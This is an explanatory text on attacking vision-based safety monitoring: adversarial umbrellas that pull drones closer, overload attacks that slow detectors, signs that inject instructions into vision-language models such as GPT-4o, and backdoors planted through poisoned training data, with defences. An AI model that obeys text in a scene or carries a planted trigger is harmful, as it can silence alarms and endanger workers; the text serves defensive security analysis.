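A tracker's memory can bridge gaps in detection, but an attacker can also exploit it. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) attacked drones that follow a selected person in a closed loop. The conference version appeared at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) in February 2026.

The operator of such a drone first draws a box around the person. The tracker stores that picture as a template and searches each new frame for the best match. The control software turns the drone to keep the box in the centre, and flies forward or back to keep the box at its original size. Many drones estimate distance only from the box. An object of real size s at distance d has the size

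p = f × s / d

in the picture, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. If the box shrinks to half its width, the software treats the person as twice as far away and flies the drone forward.

The attacker opens an umbrella with a computed pattern, hides at least their upper body behind it and points it at the drone. The pattern makes the tracker place its box on a small part of the umbrella. The drone then approaches until that part looks as large as the person did at the start, which happens at the distance

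d = λ × r × d₀.

Here d₀ is the starting distance, λ is the size of the umbrella relative to the person, and r is the size of the box relative to the umbrella. If the umbrella is as large as the person and the box is a third as wide as the umbrella, a drone that started at 12 metres stops at 4 metres.

The formula is correct if r is a ratio of lengths. But elsewhere Xie and colleagues define r as a ratio of areas and state that a value of 0.5 halves the distance. A box with half the umbrella's area is 71% as wide, so it would bring the drone to only 71% of its original distance.

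The drone keeps moving closer only if r keeps falling during the approach. Xie and colleagues simulated how the umbrella looks at a series of shrinking distances and computed one pattern that produces an ever smaller box, a method they call progressive distance-pulling. Designing the pattern requires white-box access to the tracking model, which an attacker could get by buying the same drone and reverse-engineering it. The attacker also needs videos of people being followed.

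The attack mainly targets drones within 20 metres, the typical limit for consumer drones that follow people. In phone camera recordings, the umbrellas worked well up to that distance, and some might work at 30 or 40 metres.

#### Trials on the ground and in the air

For the white-box trials, Xie and colleagues built their own drone and tested four trackers. For safety, the experimenter carried the drone towards the umbrella instead of flying it, and stopped when the box had returned to its original size. The trials started from seven distances between 6 and 12 metres, with the same location and person as in the videos used to compute the patterns.

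The researchers made progressive patterns for two trackers. These patterns brought the drone to within half a metre in every trial, while the ordinary patterns never did. The 100% success rate for coming within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, is weaker evidence because some trials started inside that range. The trials also left out wind, control delays and obstacle avoidance because the researchers carried the drone by hand.

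Xie and colleagues then flew three commercial drones without knowledge of their software, ten times each:

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Came within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Already inside | Already inside | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Already inside | Already inside | 80% |

A result of 60% from only ten flights is compatible with a true rate between about 26% and 88%. The two drones that crashed also had only a short distance to cover. But the pattern was fairly clearly the cause, because a plain black umbrella had no effect on any of the drones in ten repeated tests, and the Mini 4 Pro's remote control showed the tracking box shrinking onto a small part of the pattern.

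Only one umbrella worked on the commercial drones. Its pattern looked like a standing person, and Xie and colleagues had computed it against a transformer-based tracker called MixFormer, without the progressive method. In digital tests, patterns made without that method transferred to other trackers with an average score of 13.1%, compared with 4.0% for progressive ones. The 100% result and the commercial results therefore come from different patterns, and an attacker without access to the model would have to give up some of the pulling effect to get a pattern that transfers better.

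The building site's drone hovers at 50 metres and does not follow anyone, so FlyTrap does not apply to it. A site that used a drone to follow a particular worker or vehicle would be exposed, but only if the drone was following the attacker. In an online survey of 200 people, 79% saw nothing abnormal in using an umbrella on a dry day, but a foreman would probably question someone crouching behind one beside a crane.

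#### Checks for consistency over time

A sudden change in a tracked box can reveal an attack. Xie and colleagues tested two defences that check for such inconsistencies, using their recorded videos with the attack patterns added digitally. The table gives average alarm rates over four trackers. The last column shows the results when the attacker knew the defence and computed the pattern to pass its checks.

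| Defence | What it checks | No attack | FlyTrap | Adapted FlyTrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | Whether the last ten boxes have the shape and movement of a pedestrian | 0.7% | 60.7% | 2.8% |
| VOGUES | Whether the tracker agrees with a separate detector and the person's posture over time | 3.7% | 88.8% | 52.4% |

Adapting the pattern reduced the attack's effectiveness by at most about ten percentage points. VOGUES still raised the alarm about half the time, but it also did so for 66.3% of ordinary umbrellas. An operator in a park would have to ignore most of these alarms, though an alarm for any umbrella could be acceptable on a site where nobody has a reason to hide behind a large object.

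A third defence, VisionGuard, checks for unusual vehicle movements. In a simulation, it missed FlyTrap even at settings strict enough to flag normal flight, because the box shrank smoothly and the drone moved as if the person were walking away. The simulation used a single attack sequence of about 130 frames.

Xie and colleagues found no adversarial training designed for such trackers. One existing method cleans each frame before tracking, but they consider it too slow for live use. A range sensor would be a more direct check, since it would show the drone getting closer to the person even when the shrinking box makes the person appear to move away.

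For a fixed camera, software can check where tracks end. People normally leave the frame at its edge or behind a known obstacle, so a track that stops in open ground should trigger a warning. This would catch someone who unfolds an adversarial pattern in view of the camera, but not someone who arrives wearing it, because the system would never start a track for them.

The umbrella also loses its effect when the camera sees it at an angle. In digital tests, the attack tolerated an aiming error of about 10 degrees and became much weaker at 30. If patterns against detectors behave similarly, the viewing directions of two cameras would need to differ by roughly 60 degrees, because an attacker can point the pattern halfway between them and it must still be 30 degrees off for both. Two cameras that are each 8 metres from the worker would then need to be 8 metres apart.

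### Overload attacks

An overload attack gives the device so much work that it falls behind the live video. The detector may still find a worker, but the siren sounds after he has reached the danger.

These attacks originally targeted non-maximum suppression, the step that removes duplicate boxes. *Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022) presents a single disturbance that attackers can add to any picture. It fills the picture with "phantom" detections but preserves the real ones, so the attack can go unnoticed for longer. A later attack, Overload, raised the confidence of as many boxes as possible and targeted edge devices with little computing power.

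Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can't Slow me Down*, explain why extra boxes cost so much time. The software compares boxes with each other in pairs, so above a certain number of candidates C, the processing time grows with C². Five times as many boxes then take 25 times as long. Moving boxes between the graphics processor and the main processor adds a delay proportional to C. To keep up with the video, a device must satisfy

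αC²/S + βC/B < T − T_model.

S is the speed at which the processor compares boxes, B the speed of data transfer, and α and β are constants measured for the device. T is the time available per frame, and T_model is the time the neural network needs. Solving for C gives the largest number of boxes the device can handle:

C_max = (S/2α) × (√(β²/B² + 4α(T − T_model)/S) − β/B).

The paper prints a minus sign under the root, which would make the limit fall as the available time grows.

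At 30 frames a second, a camera system has 33.3 milliseconds to process each frame. The smallest YOLO11 model takes about 23 milliseconds at the speed Ye and Kyrkou measured at 10 watts, which leaves about 10 milliseconds to spare. The medium-sized model has no spare time even at 40 watts. On the small Jetson computers that Wang and colleagues (2024) tested, comparing bounding boxes was the bottleneck, while desktop graphics cards spent most of the time moving data.

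Their defence is adversarial training that concentrates on the background, where phantom objects appear most easily. On a Jetson Orin NX under attack, it raised processing speed from 13 to 43 frames a second. A simpler defence is to cap the number of boxes, but a high cap lets many phantoms through, and a low one can discard real people in a crowd.

#### Detectors without duplicate removal

Newer detectors such as YOLO26 do not use non-maximum suppression, so this attack route does not work against them. The tracker is still exposed because it compares every existing track with every new box. Its work grows with the number of tracks times the number of boxes, and matching tracks to boxes can take even longer. Phantom boxes also start false tracks, which add work in later frames.

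*TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a Jetson AGX Orin, a more powerful embedded computer, with street footage recorded from a car. The attacker knows the detector's weights and adds the same precomputed disturbance to every frame. The detector's processing time changed by no more than 1%, so the slowdown came from the tracker.

When the disturbance could change each colour value by at most 8 of 255 levels, the total time with ByteTrack, a common tracker, rose by a factor of 1.47 with YOLOv10, 1.18 with YOLO26 and 1.09 with RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector. No frame missed its 33-millisecond deadline. At 32 levels, the time with YOLOv10 rose by a factor of 6.9, and 62% of frames missed the deadline. Two other trackers became more than 13 times slower and missed every deadline. With YOLO26, ByteTrack's time rose by a factor of only 3.1, because the number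 of phantom boxes stopped growing at about 98 per frame, compared with 238 for YOLOv10.

At the lower, less visible strength, the attack is a modest threat to a device with spare processing time. A cheaper computer would have less of it, and the timings exclude image preparation and the decoding of the detector's output. As a defence, *TrackFlood* limits the number of boxes that enter the tracker. This largely restored the speed but also discarded many genuine detections.

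#### When a slow model becomes a late alarm

Whether a slowdown matters depends on the rest of the system. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists factors such as the slack before the deadline, whether delays accumulate in a queue, and what the system does when a result is late.

Suppose a camera delivers 30 frames a second, but an attack has slowed the device processing them to 13. If the device processes every frame in order, after ten seconds it is analysing a picture that is 5.7 seconds old, and a worker walking at 1.4 metres a second has moved 8 metres since it was taken. If the software skips to the newest frame each time, the delay does not build up. A ten-frame window then takes 0.77 seconds instead of 0.33, which is much less harmful.

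The survey distinguishes a cap on the work entering a computationally heavy stage from a cap on the results leaving it. Setting a maximum number of final detections does not protect non-maximum suppression, because by then the software has already compared all the candidates. A timer can catch an overload that the cap does not prevent by reporting a loss of view when no new result arrives within, say, half a second. A test that checks only whether the boxes are correct may miss the overload.

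The measured attacks alter pixels across the whole picture, so the attacker needs access to the video stream. An attacker with that access could replay old footage instead. *TrackFlood* cites variants that use a projector, which would require access only to the scene. The survey also covers overloads that attackers plant by poisoning training data.

### Text in the scene

Some monitoring systems send images to a vision-language model, which accepts images and text and answers in text. Such a model can describe unusual dangers that nobody has trained a detector to recognize. It can also read text in the image, so it may treat the words on a sign as an instruction.

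*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) studies signs that mislead drones and vehicles controlled by these models. Anyone nearby can read the words on the signs, unlike the hidden text in the image-scaling attacks. The attacker has no access to the vehicle or its software and does not know the model's weights, but can query the same model beforehand and knows the operator's instructions to it. A second language model proposes short phrases, and a search program then selects the wording and colours that work best across a set of pictures.

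The attacks targeted the commercial model GPT-4o and the open-weight model InternVL2.5 8B. In the landing task, a drone had to choose the safer of two roofs, and the sign was meant to send it to the crowded one. In the driving task, the sign was meant to make a car move or turn when it should brake. In the search task, the drone system CloudTrack had to find a particular police car, and the attacker labelled a different car. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted on pictures the search program had not used.

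| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Search | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |

InternVL often gave the wrong answer even with no sign in view, so the attack raised its error rate in the driving task by about 18 percentage points. GPT-4o was more vulnerable than InternVL in every task, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better ability to read text. The choice of words mattered most, but colour also had a large effect. In the landing task, the best phrases misled GPT-4o 25.5% of the time in plain colours and 72.75% after the program also optimized the colours.

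All the drone tests used simulated scenes. In a simulated flight, the drone always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but landed on the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs with the sign. The physical test used a small ground vehicle with another vehicle blocking its way. GPT-4o instructed the vehicle to move forward in 4% of cases without a sign, 88% with a printed sign on the obstacle and 93% with the sign to the side. For InternVL, the rates were 17%, 54% and 42%. In one example, GPT-4o wrote that the vehicle could collide if it moved forward, then told it to proceed because the sign suggested that this was safe.

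A sign needs no electronics and would hardly stand out among the building site's other signs. The subcontractor could hang one up, but would also need to know which model the system uses and what instructions the operator has given it. If a letter must be ten pixels tall to be legible, the sign's letters must be about 23 centimetres tall for the drone's full-size picture and 1.4 metres tall for the shrunken one. Letters less than 4 centimetres tall would be legible in a full-resolution picture from a fixed camera 8 metres away. Since the sign stays in place, its effect is likely to persist from frame to frame, so a rule that combines ten answers from the same model would add little protection.

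#### Separating instructions from image content

An obvious defence is to make the model accept instructions only from its operator and treat all text in the picture as part of the scene. Burbano and colleagues suggest filters that look for injected text in the picture or its effects in the answer, further training to resist such signs, and defences with mathematical guarantees. They leave all of these to future work, so their success rates apply to undefended models and do not show how well separating operator instructions from scene text would work.

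Separating commands from content would also solve only part of the problem. A model could learn to ignore a sign that tells a vehicle to proceed, but the label on the wrong police car is false information, not an instruction. In CloudTrack, the model had to judge whether the car belonged to a certain police department, and lettering on a car is normally good evidence for that. A model that made the separation perfectly could still accept the label as true. A false notice that a crane is out of service also gives no order, but it could lead a model to describe a dangerous scene as safe.

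Burbano and colleagues argue against blocking text altogether, because a vehicle on a public road may need to read a sign held up by a road worker. A fixed monitoring system has less need to read signs. The camera above the exclusion zone has to detect whether a person is inside it, and no sign on the site should affect the result.

The system can therefore let a detector and the zone map trigger the siren, and use the language model only to add a description for the operator. In the single-board system described earlier, the language model writes up facts that a detector has extracted, so text in the scene can mislead it only if the detector passes that text on. If the language model examines the picture itself, the system could let it raise additional alarms but never cancel one. A misleading sign could then still cause a false alarm or a wrong description, but it could not silence the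 siren for a worker the detector has found.

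## Poisoned training data and how it differs from evasion

Poisoning corrupts the training data so that the detector learns faulty behavior, whereas evasion uses something like a misleading sign or a printed patch to fool a detector that is already trained. In the most studied form of poisoning, the backdoor, the detector finds workers as usual except when a trigger chosen by the attacker appears in the image.

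### Routes into the training data and the weights

Suppose the building site's supplier downloads a published detector, trains it further on public images and 20,000 frames from the site, and pays a contractor to draw the bounding boxes. Each step relies on people the supplier does not control.

Anyone who can contribute images to a public dataset, or alter the copy that the supplier downloads, can poison it. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025), a study of poisoning in military object detection, assumes that developers will not inspect every image in a large open dataset because there are too many. However, the attacker cannot choose which suppliers use the data or how much other data they mix in.

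A labelling contractor can poison the training data without altering the images. Deleting the box around a worker trains the detector to treat that spot as background, and comparing the images with the originals would not reveal the deletion.

Downloaded weights may already contain a backdoor, and a supplier who trains them further never sees the training images that created it. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which backdoors in pretrained networks passed to the models that others built on them.

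In federated learning, each device trains on its own footage and sends only its weight changes to a server, which averages them and sends the result back to all devices. This keeps images of people on site but prevents anyone at the server from checking them. In a plain average over thirteen devices, each counts for one thirteenth, but a compromised device can report an exaggerated change that outweighs the others. Abbasi and colleagues also describe attacks that spread a backdoor over several devices so that each contribution looks less suspicious. Limiting the size of each contribution restricts a single device but is less effective against a group whose members all stay within the limit.

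An attacker can also place the trigger where a camera will film it and wait for the supplier to use the footage for training. Liezenga and colleagues describe a military version, in which an adversary attaches patches to vehicles or buildings that the other side is likely to film. They caution that it is not yet clear whether patches placed in a real scene have the same effect as digitally inserted ones.

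### The backdoor formula

The usual method inserts a trigger into some of the training pictures and changes their annotations. Simplified from Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *DETOUR*, it is

x' = x · (1 − m) + t · m, with y' = η(y).

- x is a normal training picture, and x' is the poisoned version.
- t is the trigger.
- m is the mask. It is 1 where the trigger replaces the picture and 0 elsewhere, and values in between blend the two.
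- y is the correct annotation, meaning the boxes and their classes.
- η is the attacker's rule for changing the annotation.

The poisoning ratio is ρ = N_p / N, where N_p is the number of poisoned pictures and N the size of the whole training set. The training program then looks for the weights θ that minimize

Σ_clean L(f_θ(x), y) + Σ_poisoned L(f_θ(x'), η(y)),

where f_θ is the detector and L measures how far its output is from the annotation. This is ordinary training. The program treats both sums alike, and the detector learns the trigger because it reliably predicts the changed annotation. Unlike an adversarial patch, the trigger can stay fixed while the weights adapt to it.

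The rule η determines what the backdoor does. In an object disappearance attack, η deletes the box, so the detector learns to report nothing where it should report a worker. In a misclassification attack, η keeps the box but changes its class, for example from "person" to "stop sign". Either attack can make the system miss a danger if its alarm rule checks only for people. In a generation attack, η adds boxes for objects that are not there, which can cause false alarms.

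Researchers call a poisoning attack clean-label if it leaves every annotation correct, and dirty-label if it uses false annotations. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) describes a clean-label attack called Align, which puts triggers only in the background of training images. The detector learns to treat the trigger as a sign of empty background and later ignores an object that carries it.

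### Small patches as triggers

Some earlier studies overstated how effective backdoors were because they counted a misclassification attack as successful whenever the detector reported the attacker's class, even if it also reported the correct one. Dunnett and colleagues retested an attack called BadDet on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. Three detectors reported the attacker's class for more than 99% of the triggered objects, but still reported the correct class for 45% to 76% of them. On the building site, the siren would still sound for a worker detected as both classes, because one correct box is enough to trigger it.

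Earlier disappearance attacks had mixed results. UBA hid 29% of objects from the detector FCOS and 44% from Faster R-CNN, but 98% from the transformer-based DINO. Align hid between 32% and 38% of objects, and between 55% and 80% when its background triggers varied in size.

More poisoned data did not reliably fix these failures. For UBA, raising the poisoning ratio added little attack success unless it also severely damaged normal accuracy. For BadDet, a higher ratio removed the leftover correct boxes on DINO and YOLOv5, but FCOS and Faster R-CNN still produced some at a nominal ratio of 100%. Dunnett and colleagues conclude that an attacker who controls only the data cannot count on a strong backdoor.

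Their own attack, BadDet+, therefore assumes control of the training program as well. The attacker adds a penalty P to the detector's normal training loss L_det:

L = L_det + λP.

P, weighted by λ, grows steeply when a box that overlaps a triggered object still has a high confidence score for the correct class. With a poisoning ratio of 50%, the attack hid at least 97% of triggered objects in COCO from all three detectors. In the misclassification version, the detectors still assigned the correct class to at most 3% of triggered objects. On normal images, mAP fell by about one point for FCOS and Faster R-CNN but by six points for DINO, a drop that a buyer who knew the usual score might notice.

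The backdoors were less effective with physical triggers. The researchers trained detectors on traffic-sign pictures with a digital blue square, then tested them on photographs of signs carrying a real one. At fixed trigger positions, the disappearance rate was 93% to 98% in the digital test but 60% to 85% in the photographs. For YOLOv5, it fell from 93% to 66%.

YOLOv5 was also an exception to the finding that controlling the training data is not enough. In the misclassification test with real triggers, the older, data-only BadDet attack succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 68% for BadDet+. The model also still detected the correct class less often under BadDet. Since edge cameras often run YOLO models, the finding may understate the risk to them.

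The tests provide little evidence about workers who appear very small in the image. Each digital trigger was a tenth as wide as the object's shorter side, and the researchers discarded triggers narrower than four pixels, which excluded objects whose shorter side was under 40 pixels. A worker standing 8 metres from the site's fixed camera has shoulders 22 pixels wide in the model's input.

Liezenga and colleagues had less success with a modified BadDet on 1,456 pictures of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. With 20% of the training pictures poisoned, the attack on YOLOv10 succeeded at most 10% of the time. With 40% poisoned, the success rate reached 49.5%, but the detector's F1 score on normal pictures, which combines precision and recall, fell from 94.9% to 69.1%. In many cases, the detector misclassified pictures without a patch just as frequently. The false labels had apparently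 made it less accurate overall instead of teaching it to respond to a trigger. An ordinary acceptance test would reveal this damage.

### An umbrella and a mug as triggers

In *CIS-BA*, Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025) obtained much stronger results by changing only labels. Their trigger was a person holding an umbrella overhead. It was defined by the positions of the two bounding boxes, so any person and any umbrella could activate it. COCO already contained 1,779 suitable pictures, or 1.5% of the training set. The attacker either deleted the person's box in these pictures or relabelled the person as a stop sign. Someone else then trained the detectors normally.

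The test used nine real videos with 17,100 frames. In six of them, an umbrella stayed in position while the light, distance and viewing angle varied. The disappearance attack succeeded in an average of 99.7% of frames with YOLOv3 and 98.8% with YOLOv8. In the other three, the umbrella moved in and out of position. The person disappeared in about 95% to 96% of the frames that met the trigger condition and in only 0.5% to 1.6% of those that did not. This contrast makes it unlikely that the umbrella was just hiding the person from the camera. But neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and these three videos show only two people and two umbrellas, so the test is much smaller than the number of frames suggests.

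The attack lowered mAP on normal pictures by at most 0.9 points and worked reliably once the poisoning ratio exceeded 0.9%. At the site, that would mean changing labels in about 180 of the 20,000 training images. The contractor can't add pictures, so enough of the existing ones must already show the chosen combination.

Several differences may explain why label changes worked here but often failed in the tests by Dunnett and colleagues. An umbrella is large compared with a patch a tenth as wide as the object. Zhao and colleagues (2025) also tested only YOLO models and tried to hide one class, while the disappearance attacks in the other study had to work on any class. No experiment has compared the two approaches under the same conditions, so the finding that poisoning data alone is unreliable may not hold when the trigger is a large, ordinary object.

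Distance may still limit the umbrella attack. YOLOv3 makes predictions on grids of different fineness, and of the grids the researchers examined, only the coarser one responded to the trigger. They suggest that each cell of the finest grid draws on too small an area of the image to include both the person and the umbrella. A detector relies on its finest grid for people who appear very small, so the drone's detector at 50 metres might not learn this trigger.

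DETOUR assumes a malicious model provider who controls the architecture, data and training, and publishes the finished model for download. The trigger is a mug, photographed from several angles. During training, the attacker inserts it at many sizes and positions, because someone who later brings a mug into view cannot choose where in the frame it appears.

An older attack that always put its trigger in the top-left corner succeeded 94.4% of the time when the trigger appeared there, but only 20.5% on average across the whole picture. By varying the position, Liu and colleagues raised the average across positions to 91.4% over six attack goals, and to 99.4% when the goal was to hide every object of a chosen class. The poisoning ratio was 30% for misclassification and 70% for disappearance. These ratios are far too high for an outsider who can only add pictures to a dataset, but someone who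 trains the model could reach them.

The reported tests digitally inserted photographs of a real mug, at sizes of 50 and 70 pixels, into a picture 640 pixels wide. With the site's lens, a mug 10 centimetres wide spans 50 pixels only when it is about 70 centimetres from the camera. At 8 metres it spans fewer than five. Liu and colleagues observe that a detector often loses very small triggers when it reduces the picture's resolution, so an attacker on the ground would need an object closer to a metre wide.

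### A planted overload

Poisoning can also slow a detector down. In *Event Burst Trigger*, Baek, Lee and Lee (2026) attacked a detector for event cameras, which report changes in brightness at each pixel instead of complete pictures. The detector is a spiking neural network, whose workload depends on how many changes the camera reports.

The attacker controls the training data and labels but not the training program. In 5% to 20% of the recordings, the attacker inserts extra events as a trigger and keeps the correct boxes in the labels, but adds many overlapping boxes for objects that do not exist. The detector learns to produce thousands of candidate boxes when the trigger appears. As in other overload attacks, non-maximum suppression removes most of them but takes longer.

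In the strongest setting, the time for duplicate removal rose from about 0.2 to 6.7 milliseconds, up to 38 times longer according to the paper. Total time rose by only 16%, from 42.6 to 49.5 milliseconds, although the paper's table gives the increase as 22%. The extra seven milliseconds would hardly delay a siren unless frames were already piling up in a queue.

This setting also reduced mAP on normal data from 66.6% to 56.7%, so the attack would be hard to hide from anyone who compared the detector with a clean one. With half as many fake boxes and a poisoning ratio of 10%, mAP was 64.5% and duplicate removal took 1.9 milliseconds. On a Jetson Orin Nano, an edge computer, the attack raised the lowest processor load from 53% to 75%, which leaves less processing capacity for other tasks such as tracking.

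Baek and colleagues inserted all triggers digitally. The attack has not been shown to work on ordinary colour cameras like those on the building site. A detector without non-maximum suppression would not have this bottleneck.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Poisoning ratio | Physical test of the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDet+ | Pictures, labels and the training program | 50% | Yes, in photographs of traffic signs |
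| CIS-BA | Labels only | 1.5% | Yes, in nine videos |
| DETOUR | The whole model and its training | 30% or 70%, depending on the goal | No; photographs of a real mug inserted digitally |
| Event Burst Trigger | Training data and labels | 5% to 20% | No |

### Finding poisoned pictures before training

AutoDetect searches training pictures for patches without needing access to the detector. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then reconstructs it:

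1. The autoencoder learns from clean pictures, so it should reconstruct an unfamiliar patch poorly.
2. For each new picture, the software measures the average reconstruction error in every square of 25 by 25 pixels.
3. It compares the largest of these errors with the errors found in a small set of clean pictures from the same source. For the military dataset, 99 pictures were enough.
4. It flags the picture if the error is above a percentile that the user has chosen.

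The method was tested only on digital patches. With patches 25 pixels wide in images of 320 by 320 pixels, its ROC-AUC was between 94.1% and 97.0% on three datasets. It failed on patches 10 pixels wide, scoring 50.3% on COCO, no better than guessing. Matching the square to the patch size raised that score only to 63.2%. A patch showing a banana was also harder to detect than high-contrast patterns, which suggests that patches resembling everyday objects could evade detection more easily.

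Half of the test pictures were poisoned, a much larger share than a supplier would expect to find. In a set of 20,000 pictures with 200 poisoned, a scanner that catches 95% of poisoned pictures and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones would flag 190 poisoned and 990 clean pictures. Someone could check those 1,180 pictures by hand in a few hours, but only if the trigger is recognizable. CIS-BA leaves no patch to find, because the attacker doesn't change any pictures.

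Other methods test the trained detector. TRACE looks for objects whose scores stay unusually stable when the background changes. Liezenga and colleagues cite its developers' ROC-AUC scores of 92.4% and 93.9% with a YOLO detector. Detector Cleanse adds features of other objects to a box and checks whether the prediction changes as expected. In a test with 30 triggered samples, it caught only 16.7% of the misclassification samples and 3.3% of the disappearance samples from the umbrella attack. Zhao and colleagues (2025) think the added features switch the trigger off by disturbing the spatial relation between person and umbrella. They also argue that DJANGO, which tries to reconstruct a trigger from the model, will fail because it looks for a small fixed pattern, but they give no detection rate for it. Against Event Burst Trigger, STRIP scored between 49% and 55%, close to guessing.

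### A staged scene, day by day

The subcontractor on the building site has no login but can walk past the cameras every day. Suppose one fixed camera contributes 100 frames to the training set in each eight-hour shift, chosen at regular intervals. If the subcontractor shows a trigger to this camera for ten minutes a day, the expected number of frames containing it is

100 × 10 / 480 ≈ 2.1 a day.

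At 2.1 images per working day, placing the trigger in 200 images, or 1% of a 20,000-image training set, takes about 96 working days. The attacker would have to repeat the same odd behaviour in front of a camera for more than four months. Poisoning 50% of the images, as in BadDet+, would take 4,800 working days, or about 18 years.

Even 96 days is optimistic for the attacker. By then the camera has contributed 9,600 frames, almost half of the set. If all twelve fixed cameras contribute equally and the set consists only of their footage, ten minutes a day in front of one of them poisons

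1/12 × 10/480 ≈ 0.17%

of the frames, or about 35 of the 20,000, however long the attacker continues. Reaching 1% would take almost an hour a day in front of that camera, or shorter appearances before several cameras. Selection rules can change this result in either direction. A rule that favours frames around alarms helps an attacker who can set off an alarm, while a rule that removes near-duplicates works against someone who repeats the same scene.

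The labels are a larger obstacle. A human annotator who sees a worker holding a strange object still draws a box around the worker and labels it "person". Training on that frame helps the detector find people who carry the trigger, so the attacker's four months of work have improved the detector. To plant a dirty-label backdoor, the subcontractor would need help from someone who can change the labels.

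Careful annotation does not rule out a clean-label attack such as Align, because an annotator correctly draws no box around a trigger on empty ground. But Align put several triggers into each poisoned picture, and its COCO results come from digital tests, so those results are weak evidence that a few dozen staged frames would work.

#### What automatic labelling changes

Many suppliers save money by using an existing detector to propose the bounding boxes for training images. If nobody corrects them, an attacker who can fool that detector also controls the labels. For example, a pattern that hides a worker from the detector leaves that worker without a box, which is the kind of false annotation a dirty-label attack needs. The attacker can therefore use an evasion attack to poison the training data, with access only to the scene being filmed.

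An ordinary object would not work in this way, because the existing detector would still find the worker and produce the correct label. The attacker must already have an evasion pattern. If the pattern hides the worker in 80% of frames, the attacker needs 250 frames to produce 200 false labels, which takes 120 working days at the original rate. The attacker gains persistence, because retraining that might otherwise have removed the weakness may now reinforce it.

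Human checks limit this attack. An annotator who reviews a random 5% of the automatic labels will see about ten of 200 false ones and can correct them. The other 190 remain unless the annotator notices that the ten share a pattern and looks for more. A second detector with a different architecture could also help catch false labels by flagging frames on which the two detectors disagree. The experiments with BadDet+, CIS-BA, DETOUR and Event Burst Trigger did not test automatic labelling, so it is unknown how well such an attack would work.

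### Evasion and poisoning compared

| | Evasion | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Takes effect while the attacker interferes | Takes effect after training and an update |
| Access | The scene, the sensor or the video stream | The training pictures, labels, training program or weights |
| Knowledge | Often the model or a similar one; none for glare or replayed video | How the supplier collects and labels data; often little about the model |
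| Reach across devices | Cameras that receive the altered input | Every device that installs the model |
| Persistence | Usually ends when the interference ends | Lasts until someone replaces the model, and can return if the same data is used again |
| Visibility in testing | Tests with patches, glare or replayed video can reveal it | Ordinary test pictures do not contain the trigger |
| Repair | Remove the object or protect the stream; retrain if the model is fragile | Find the source, retrain from trusted data and weights, and update every device |

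An evasion attacker has to find a weakness that the detector already has, and the resulting pattern often looks strange. Because a poisoning attacker creates the weakness, the trigger can be something inconspicuous, such as an umbrella. A guard who has learned to recognize adversarial patches would therefore have no reason to stop someone carrying the trigger.

Poisoning and evasion differ less in reach than they appear to in the table. A backdoor may be present in all thirteen devices on the site, but it hides a worker only from the cameras that see the trigger. A printed patch can also work on every camera that runs the same model. Poisoning reaches further mainly when the supplier sends the model to other sites, where an accomplice could use the trigger without preparing anything.

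Poisoning is harder to test for than evasion because the tester has to guess the trigger. The test set can also hide the fault. If the supplier takes it from the poisoned site footage, it contains the same false labels, and a missed worker counts as a correct result. Test images should therefore come from a separate source and be labeled by people who did not help prepare the training set.

### Attacks that cross the line

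To use a backdoor, an attacker must poison the detector's training data, and the attacker or an accomplice must later bring the trigger into the camera's view. The camera's optics limit the trigger just as they limit an adversarial patch. A threat model for a backdoor should therefore name both the person who alters the data and the person who carries the trigger, since they may be different people with different constraints. Poisoning without a trigger doesn't require anyone to bring an object into view, but the detector then fails all the time, and Liezenga and colleagues expect a developer to notice this in testing.

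A model that learns in use removes the delay between the two attacks. Suppose a camera retrained itself every night on automatically labelled frames from that day. Ten minutes with an evasion pattern would make up 2.1% of an eight-hour shift, more than the ratio in CIS-BA, and the false labels could affect the detector the next morning. With federated learning, the change could then spread to other devices. Because nobody has to inspect or approve the data, a person in front of the camera has some of the access that a labelling contractor has. The supplier can reduce the risk by holding back new weights until they pass a fixed test and by keeping an earlier version so it can be restored.

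An attacker who replaces a model's weights does not need to poison the defender's training data. Someone who has broken into the update server can install a detector that they trained elsewhere, and a scan of the supplier's training images will find nothing wrong. The scan will also find nothing if the supplier downloads a model that already has a backdoor.

Smaller changes to the weights can be enough. Abbasi and colleagues describe attacks that use a model prepared to look harmless until a single bit changes in the device's memory, and another attack that flips one bit in a normally trained model. The hardware monitor TERMon, mentioned earlier, assumes this kind of fault. Poisoning in the broad sense therefore includes altered weights as well as altered data, and a threat model should specify which it covers.

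### Why a defence against one attack often misses the other

Evasion defences usually assume that the training data is sound and that the input may be hostile. Adversarial training, for example, relies on correct labels, and if some are false, the model learns the backdoor too. Defences against poisoning assume the opposite, so a supplier who removes every poisoned picture still delivers a detector that someone can fool with a patch computed after training.

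Defences that search the live picture for suspicious regions could catch a backdoor trigger that looks like a patch, and some can also be used to scan training data. Liezenga and colleagues tried this with the patch-removal method PAD, which had a ROC-AUC of 90.2% on their military pictures but only 63.3% on the more varied COCO pictures. Such methods have less to detect when the trigger is an ordinary object. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found no unusually concentrated region when they mapped what had influenced the poisoned detector, so GuardAI's SaliSAM would probably have little to paint over.

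A second detector with a different architecture can help against a patch that does not transfer to it. It helps less against poisoning if both detectors learn from the same data, since the umbrella attack worked on both YOLOv3 and YOLOv8. The second detector therefore also needs separate training data. Signing the video does not help, because footage of a staged scene is still genuine.

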